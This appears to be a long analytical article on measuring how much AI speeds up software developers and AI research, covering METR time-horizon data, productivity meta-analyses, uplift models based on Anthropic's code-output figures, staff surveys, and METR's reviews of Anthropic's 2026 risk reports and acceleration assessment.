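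The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any one model. The 95% interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 set, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times are consistently too high or too low, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

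### Why longer tasks don't mean proportionally more uplift

A 5.7-fold longer time horizon doesn't make anyone 5.7 times as productive. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends half that time on five coding tasks that take four hours each by hand. She gives each task to an agent with a four-hour time horizon, which succeeds half the time. She needs half an hour to instruct it and check the result, and when it fails she does the task herself. Each task takes her 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours on average, so the week's work takes 32.5 hours and her speed multiplier is 1.23.

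If the agent's time horizon grows 5.7-fold and its odds of success grow in proportion, it succeeds on 85% of these tasks. Each task then takes her 1.1 hours on average, so the week's work takes 25.5 hours and her multiplier is 1.57. Even an agent that never failed would raise her multiplier only to 1.78, because she would still have to instruct the agent, check its work and do the other half of her job. Her gain could be larger if the better agent also took over some of that other half or made new kinds of work worthwhile.

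It could also be smaller. METR warns that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, which take more work to fix. If each remaining failure takes the developer eight hours to fix instead of four, her multiplier is 1.40.

Each doubling of the time horizon is also not an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

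The tasks in the benchmark also differ from most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. A model may therefore save experts working on familiar code much less time than its time horizon suggests.

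METR's November update added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Success on real work also varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

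Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data like these with benchmarks. He calculated that time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long on benchmarks as in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as in real work at Google. The ratios are rough, because he inferred the benchmark horizons from a separate index of model capability. Some of the failures may also have been on research tasks that nobody could have completed. But even if the true gap is several times smaller, a benchmark would be a poor substitute for measuring uplift directly.

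### How much results differ between settings

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. It converted each estimate to Hedges' g, the difference in average outcome between people with and without AI, divided by the outcome's standard deviation and corrected for small samples. The average g was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If output follows a bell curve, a g of 0.33 would put the average programmer with AI ahead of 63% of those without it.

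The effects vary widely around the average. Chance explains only about 1% of the variation between the estimates, and the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.47. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.6 and 1.3, and AI reduces productivity in roughly a quarter of settings.

AI helped most in the laboratory, where the average effect was 0.73. The average was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither distinguishable from zero. The type of setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues suggest that simplified laboratory tasks exaggerate the gains people can expect in everyday work.

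Part of this gap may come from the unit of measurement. Output in real jobs is very uneven, which makes the standard deviation large and g small. A 20% gain is a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 40% of average output, but only 0.13 if it is 150%.

The choice of outcome measure could also contribute. Nine of the studies measured completion time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether this choice affected the results. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of the setting, because half of the studies took place in laboratories, where researchers usually time tasks.

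Studies with a lower risk of bias may also find smaller effects. Their average effect was 0.08, compared with 0.50 in the other studies, although this difference could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis also covers ten studies of students learning to program, which found an average improvement in exam results of 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Students did much better in exams that allowed AI (0.76) but no better in exams that didn't (−0.06). These results don't suggest that using AI makes people worse at working without it, an effect that would inflate measured uplift. However, they come from beginners, not from professionals who have stopped practising their skills without AI.

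The average effect on productivity stayed about the same as Maier and colleagues added studies in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains. However, an average that includes every earlier study changes slowly. If the first 15 estimates averaged 0.30 and the newest was 0.80, the average would rise only to 0.33. Their search also ended in December 2025, so the result provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

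### Carrying an estimate to another workplace

If AI's effect depends on the kind of work, researchers can adjust an estimate for a workplace with a different mix of work. Suppose a trial includes 80 tasks on code the developers know well and 20 on unfamiliar code. A company where 70% of tasks involve unfamiliar code wants to use the result.

| | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code | Overall change in time |
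|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time with AI | 10% more | 30% less | |
| Share of tasks in the trial | 80% | 20% | 2% more |
| Share of tasks at the company | 30% | 70% | 18% less |

The overall change is the average of the two effects, weighted by the share of each kind of task. In the trial it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, a slight slowdown. For the company it is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 30 = −18, a substantial speedup. The same method works for a different mix of workers, such as junior and senior developers.

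This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Both kinds of task take equally long on average without AI. Otherwise, the weights should be shares of working time.
- AI has the same effect on each kind of task at the company as in the trial. This fails if the company's unfamiliar code is much larger or worse documented, or if it uses a different AI model.
- The trial includes every kind of task the company does. METR's first trial had no newcomers to its projects, so no weighting can turn its result into an estimate for newcomers.
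- The company knows its own mix of tasks.

Researchers may have to guess that mix. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) covers methods for doing this, and the simplest is to try a range of values. If between 50% and 90% of the company's tasks involve unfamiliar code, AI saves between 10% and 26% of the time. Data from the wrong population can also mislead. *Weight a Minute*, a 2025 simulation study of diabetes patients, found that weighting a trial to match an unrepresentative population gives a biased estimate for the intended one. Public GitHub projects, for example, would be a poor guide to the mix of work inside a bank.

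Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Each unfamiliar task in the example counts 3.5 times (0.7 ÷ 0.2) and each familiar one 0.375 times, so the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2022) showed that precision falls further if researchers adjust for a characteristic that differs between the trial and the target population but doesn't change the treatment's effect, such as the type of keyboard developers use.

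### Trials that could keep up

Reweighting can't predict the effect of a model that nobody in the trial used, so researchers need new data as the tools change.

In a **rolling trial**, researchers recruit continuously. Developers keep submitting tasks, a coin flip decides whether they may use AI on each one, and the researchers publish an estimate every quarter. Each estimate uses only three months of data, which doubles the margin of error compared with a full year. If a full year gives a margin of 10 percentage points, each quarterly estimate has a margin of 20, and the change from one quarter to the next has a margin of 28. The mix of people and tasks will also drift, so researchers would have to reweight each quarter to the same mix. Some developers will refuse to work without AI, as METR found in its second trial.

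**Repeated panels** survey or observe the same people every few months. Nobody has to give up AI, and researchers can see how tools, tasks and working habits change. Panels can also show whether individuals change their minds, which polls that reach different people each year can't. The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools in Stack Overflow's annual survey fell from over 70% to 60% in 2025, but this may reflect a change in who responded. Panels lose members, though. Only 60% of the eligible engineers in the first round of the 2024–2025 survey completed the second. A panel also has no control group, so it relies on people's guesses about how they would work without AI.

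**Randomised early access** gives a new model to a random half of a company's staff a few weeks before the rest. Everyone keeps the tools they already had, so people have little reason to refuse to take part. An AI company could do this with each model before releasing it, and so estimate how much the new model adds to the old one in people's real jobs. METR's comparison of two Anthropic models couldn't provide such an estimate because it used a single assigned task.

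But the gain from one new model may be small, so these trials have to be large. Suppose the standard deviation of monthly output across workers equals the average, and the new model raises output by 10%. The company would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If each person's earlier output had a correlation of 0.7 with their later output, adjusting for it would reduce the number needed to about 800 in each group. A few weeks is also too short for people to learn what the new model can do. A longer trial would give them more practice, but the company would have to keep its best model from half of its staff for longer.

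## From faster researchers to faster AI progress: the models

Without trials of this kind, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have to rely on figures that AI companies publish, such as how much code each engineer writes. Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The coding speedup is how much faster people write code with AI. Researcher uplift is how much AI raises a researcher's total output when the company's computing power, or compute, stays the same. AI R&D acceleration is how much AI speeds up overall AI progress. Researcher uplift is usually smaller than the coding speedup because researchers do more than write code, and AI R&D acceleration is smaller still because progress also depends on compute.

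### A fixed mix of work

As in the earlier example, a researcher who codes for half of her time and becomes ten times as fast at it has a multiplier of only 1.8. More generally,

U = 1 ÷ (1 − β + β ÷ g)

where U is researcher uplift, β is the share of her time that went on coding before AI, and g is the coding speedup. With β at one half, a hundredfold speedup gives 1.98, and no speedup can give more than 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after a rule about programs in which only some steps run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the same logic to organisations.

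The formula assumes she keeps doing the same mix of coding and other work. But someone who codes ten times as fast might run a quick experiment instead of spending a day reasoning about its likely result. The formula therefore gives her uplift on her old tasks, and her value uplift can be higher if she switches to work that AI has made faster.

### An estimate from code output

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. A fixed mix of work can't explain this rise. If coding took half of the engineers' time and every line required the same amount of other work as before, even instant coding would only have doubled their output.

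In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, using a model in which people can change their mix of work. The estimate is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Here Y is the value of someone's research, C is how much code they produce, and R is how much other work they do, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Each is measured as a multiple of its level before AI. A 1% increase in code raises the value of the research by about β%. The share of time on coding that maximizes this value stays the same however fast people become at coding.

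Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other work, so R stays at 1. He sets β to 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. An eightfold coding speedup then gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5 = 2.83, compared with 1.78 under the fixed-mix formula.

The estimate depends heavily on β, which Kwa considers very uncertain. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took up 30% of research time before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

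### Why substitutability hardly matters

Cobb-Douglas sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, to 1. A constant-elasticity function allows other values:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Code and other work are complements if σ is below 1, and substitutes that can partly replace each other if it is above 1.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the coding speedup g, but it has to be consistent with the eightfold rise in code. If M is the rise in code output and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, then

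U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

For each value of σ, Kwa finds the speedup that makes M equal to 8 and then calculates the uplift.

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for σ between 0.5 and 2, because changes in how researchers divide their time almost offset differences in the coding speedup. If code and other work are complements, researchers move time from coding to other work, so coding must have become very fast for them to produce eight times the code. If the two are substitutes, researchers move most of their time into coding, and a fivefold speedup is enough.

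The close cancellation is a coincidence. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes ln U by about

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when M is e² (about 7.4) and only 0.08 when M is 8. When M is much larger, the choice of σ matters a great deal.

Kwa also uses the calculation to rule out strong complements. He thinks Anthropic's researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that the coding speedup is below 23, so σ should be at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow the range for σ by recording what share of their time its researchers spend coding. If that share is now more than half, σ is probably above 1.

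### How much of the code is useful

If β is one half, researcher uplift is above 2 only if the amount of useful code rose more than fourfold. Kwa's conclusion that uplift is probably above 2 therefore depends on the eightfold figure overstating the increase by less than a factor of two. Anthropic itself calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. Kwa takes a rough central figure of 1.83 times as many lines from METR's first trial. Dividing the eightfold growth in code per person by 1.83 leaves 4.4, which gives an uplift of 2.1. But he doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Verbosity could explain that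 rise only if newer models were far wordier than earlier ones, and he has seen little sign of this. He concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow.

AI may also speed up routine code more than code in which mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa assumes that when routine code becomes eight times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes only twice as fast. If routine code took up 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

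Some of the code does something new but adds little to the research, such as code for Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI makes them quick. At METR, people have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa replies that his model already assumes diminishing returns to code. He also argues that such code can't be worthless, because if a task takes an hour with AI instead of 25 by hand, and someone thinks it worth the hour, then it is worth at least 4% of the core code they could have written in those 25 hours.

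That minimum is too low to settle the question. Suppose an engineer produces the same core code as before, plus seven times that amount of extra code worth only 4% as much per line. She now produces 1.28 times as much useful code, and her uplift is 1.13. Kwa thinks such an extreme case is unlikely because people now write very little code by hand, so they must be getting some speedup on important code too.

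Other ways of counting output suggest that lines of code are a poor guide. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised lines on GitHub about as much as at Anthropic but releases by only 20%, although many of those developers were occasional contributors. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as they came to use the agent more. Putting 1.67 into the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of only 1.3. This count covers an earlier period than the eightfold figure, so it doesn't show how much pull requests had grown by mid-2026.

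### Whether people use their time well

The model uses people's choice to write code as evidence of the code's value, which is misleading if they spend more time coding than is good for their research. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast and engineers respond by coding for 80% of their time instead of 50%. Their code output rises 5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 8-fold, as at Anthropic, but their other work falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 of its old level. With Cobb-Douglas, their uplift is √(8 × 0.4) = 1.8, but the model would give 2.83 based on their code output. If they had kept coding for half of their time, their uplift would have been higher, at √5 = 2.2.

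Kwa thinks this kind of mistake is plausible, because coding with AI is often more fun than it used to be and company policy may encourage it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, but engineers may still prefer work whose results are easy to see. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which can be an excellent use of engineers' time for the business without speeding up AI research.

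The figure also depends on who counts as an engineer. Anthropic's chart divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise without anyone becoming more productive, and if salespeople started making small changes, it would fall. Kwa doubts that either effect matters much.

Uneven gains among engineers could matter more. The eightfold figure is an average, and Kwa notes that it doesn't describe the median contributor. If 10 of 100 engineers produce 71 times as much code as before and the other 90 produce no more than before, average code output is eight times as high. But the ten each have an uplift of √71 ≈ 8.4 and the other 90 have an uplift of 1, so the average uplift is about 1.7.

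Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, thinks an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible, but he also thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. That would make the uplift 1.6. He also gives more weight than Kwa does to the question of who counts.

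After these objections, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that his model counts only AI's effect on coding speed. If AI also made other research work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would become 3.2. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is closer to Rush. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 when Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4.

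Nobody outside Anthropic can resolve this disagreement from the line count alone, because an uplift of 1.6 and one of 2.8 both fit an eightfold rise in code. The company could help settle it by having people rate how much a random sample of the code helped the research, and by having AI remove unnecessary lines from old and new code to see how much shorter each becomes.

### Bottlenecks in testing and checking

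AI can also slow other work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as people produce more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. If checking AI's output makes the rest of a researcher's job take 25% longer, R falls to 0.8 and the uplift drops from 2.83 to √(8 × 0.8) ≈ 2.5.

A backlog of ideas can grow even while researchers test more ideas than before, if they think of new ones faster still. Choosing the best ten of 50 ideas may also be more useful than testing the only ten they have. But Anthropic notes that experiments use compute even when they take almost none of a person's time, so researchers who test more ideas may have to wait for compute.

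### From research labour to AI progress

To convert researcher uplift into AI R&D acceleration, Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

A = L^0.55 × K^0.45

A is how much faster AI research progresses, L is the increase in research labour and K is the increase in compute. L refers to serial speed, as if every researcher did everything L times as fast. Hiring L times as many researchers would help less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and wait for each other's results.

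If compute stays the same, K is 1, and an uplift of 2.83 becomes an acceleration of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.6 becomes 1.3. Doubling the pace of progress would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which takes 12.4 times as much useful code if coding was half of the job. This partly explains how Kwa's estimate can be compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress.

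Holding compute fixed isolates the contribution of AI assistance, but companies are also buying more chips. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by itself makes research 3^0.45 = 1.6 times as fast. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI assistance would contribute only a factor of 2.

The formula may also leave out part of AI progress. Companies improve their models by finding better algorithms and by training with more compute, and faster researchers don't directly provide more compute. If half of ordinary progress comes from bigger training runs and the formula covers only the other half, then speeding up research by a factor of 1.77 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.77 ≈ 1.39.

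### Where the exponents come from

Greenblatt's exponents are rough estimates that nobody has measured directly. One way to estimate an exponent is to ask how much a company's research would slow down if it lost nine tenths of its compute. A slowdown by a factor of 2.8 implies an exponent of 0.45, because 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same compute as today's AI companies but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress than today's companies should expect one with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make much more.

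Other researchers give labour much less weight. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so faster researchers would not speed it up. The paper makes this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the model.

The data don't settle whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two statistical models. Compute and labour were substitutes in the first but complements in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier AI models. Experiments on frontier models need more compute as those models grow, so a company may be able to run only a few even if it has far more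 chips than before.

The table shows how much this matters. It varies the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, while keeping Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 as weights and holding compute fixed.

| How labour and compute combine | Acceleration if uplift is 2.83 | Acceleration if uplift is 6.7 | Limit with unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
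| Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | 1.8 | 2.8 | None |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | 1.9 | 3.5 | None |

As long as labour matters at all, the choice makes little difference at an uplift of 2.83, but it matters much more at higher uplifts. With an elasticity of 0.5, researcher uplift would have to reach 11 rather than 3.5 for progress to double.

The thought experiment about slow companies doesn't rule out such a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, making researchers ten times slower would cut progress to about a sixth, but making them ten times faster would only double it. Someone can therefore agree that the slow company would do badly and still expect little from the fast one. This would require human researchers to be working close to the speed at which compute becomes the main constraint. That may not be a coincidence, since companies choose how many researchers to hire and how many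 chips to buy, and may have kept the two roughly in balance.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. Researchers with more time could, for example, plan experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models. The evidence is too weak to show how far labour could replace compute if researchers became ten times as fast.

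### The 45-fold figure

Anthropic has since published a much larger figure. In its amended stock-market filing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company reports that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day from July to September 2026 as in 2024. If coding takes up half of research time, this figure, taken at face value, implies a researcher uplift of √45 = 6.7 and an acceleration of 6.7^0.55 = 2.8.

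The baseline is unlikely to explain the jump from 8 to 45, because output per engineer hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Both figures count code that engineers add to the company's code base, but Anthropic may have changed which code or which people it includes. A 5.6-fold rise in one quarter would be much larger than the rises in the previous two quarters, when code per person grew 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold. Better agents or a broader count could explain the difference.

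AI's measured share of code can depend a lot on which code is counted. In an older estimate, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put that share at about half of merged lines but closer to 90% of all code that was even slightly useful, including scripts run only once. If both counts included the same number of human-written lines, the broader one would cover five times as much code.

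Claude's share of the code raises another doubt. According to the filing, it was more than 90% in September. If it was exactly 90%, the remaining 10% per engineer would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, and people who mostly direct agents are surely not writing that much by hand. Either Claude wrote about 98% of the code, or much of the rest came from other software. Anthropic said that in an earlier count, the lines it did not attribute to Claude included automatically generated code.

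Even if the figure is accurate, the model gives a much less precise estimate from it than from the eightfold rise. Repeating the constant-elasticity calculation with M = 45 gives an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and 12.2 when σ is 2. The lower uplift would require people to code about 550 times as fast as before AI and spend only 4% of their time coding, which seems implausible. With Greenblatt's exponents, the two uplifts correspond to accelerations of 2.0 and 4.0.

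Anthropic doesn't appear to believe its progress had sped up this much. In the same filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company writes that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on expectations for future models. If that definition amounts to a doubling, researcher uplift was still below about 3.5. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, useful code would then have risen less than 12.4-fold. The 45-fold figure would overstate that rise by a factor of at least 3.6, which is more than Rush's discount for the eightfold figure.

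## Evidence from inside AI companies

Besides counting lines of code, Anthropic has surveyed its staff about AI's effect on their work, measured how much of its research Claude leads, and let METR examine internal data. The resulting speedup estimates, none of which comes from a randomised trial, range from less than 2x to 12x, largely because they measure different things.

### Staff surveys

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each new model. One of them, apparently for Claude Opus 4.5, included productivity estimates from heavy users of the model. According to *wunan's shortform*, the median estimate was a factor of 2 and the mean was above 3. The mean was probably higher because a few people gave very large answers. Heavy users may also gain more from AI than their colleagues do, so even accurate answers could overstate the gain for the company as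 a whole.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Respondents estimated how much they produced with it compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The question excluded projects that people took on only because of AI, so respondents were estimating something close to uplift on old tasks. But they still had to imagine working without AI, which the developers in METR's first trial did badly.

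"Four times as much output" can also mean several things. One is a fourfold rise in serial speed, the L in Greenblatt's formula. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a rise that large as very unlikely. Its low-confidence guess, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the post, was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering.

### METR's criticism of the February survey

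Anthropic also used a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the model could not automate research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

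METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer that respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the results would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was zero.

Anthropic contacted the five people who first chose a higher answer and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with people who gave high answers can bias the result downward even if nobody feels pressured, because it corrects answers that were mistakenly high but not those that were mistakenly low. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as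 a "no".

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its introduction told respondents that Anthropic would use the results to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem.

A more basic objection was that a question about replacing researchers would not measure how much AI sped up their work. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research directions, progress could become much faster even though everyone kept their jobs.

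METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. It recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested that Anthropic track how efficient its algorithms were becoming and how much it spent on different research inputs.

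### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks, which it collected from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used.

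A separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

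This share doesn't measure speedup. If Claude took over 26% of researchers' original workload, needed no supervision and changed nothing else, their uplift would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35. The real figure could be higher because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or lower because supervision takes time. The jump from 1% to 26% could also overstate how much the model improved. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them above it.

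Claude's share of the work can also rise because the company does more work. If Claude runs thousands of experiments that nobody would have run by hand, it leads a larger share of all experiments without taking over any that people used to do. A reader of Redwood Research's blog therefore considered the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. Claude models also both described and rated the tasks, so Anthropic would need people to rate a random sample to show whether the models exaggerate Claude's role.

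Google has reported that AI generates 50% of its new code, a figure cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has reported how often agents complete its internal research tasks. Neither figure measures how much faster AI makes the company's researchers.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

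Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report that it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

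The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Progress in capabilities must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, caused the increase.

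In November, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of October 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a much broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its methods. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models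 itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it used the date when most employees got access.

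| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, both of which matter at least as much.

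These assumptions matter because a point on the index may not represent the same amount of improvement at every score. Suppose a company's best score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, so that progress seems 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If each point above 110 represents only 60% as much improvement as a point below it, the second year's 19 points equal 11.4 of the earlier ones, and progress was 1.14 times as fast. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

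The estimate also depends on which models are included. With only public models, an observer could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old pace. Including newer unreleased models makes a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an Anthropic system card.

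METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

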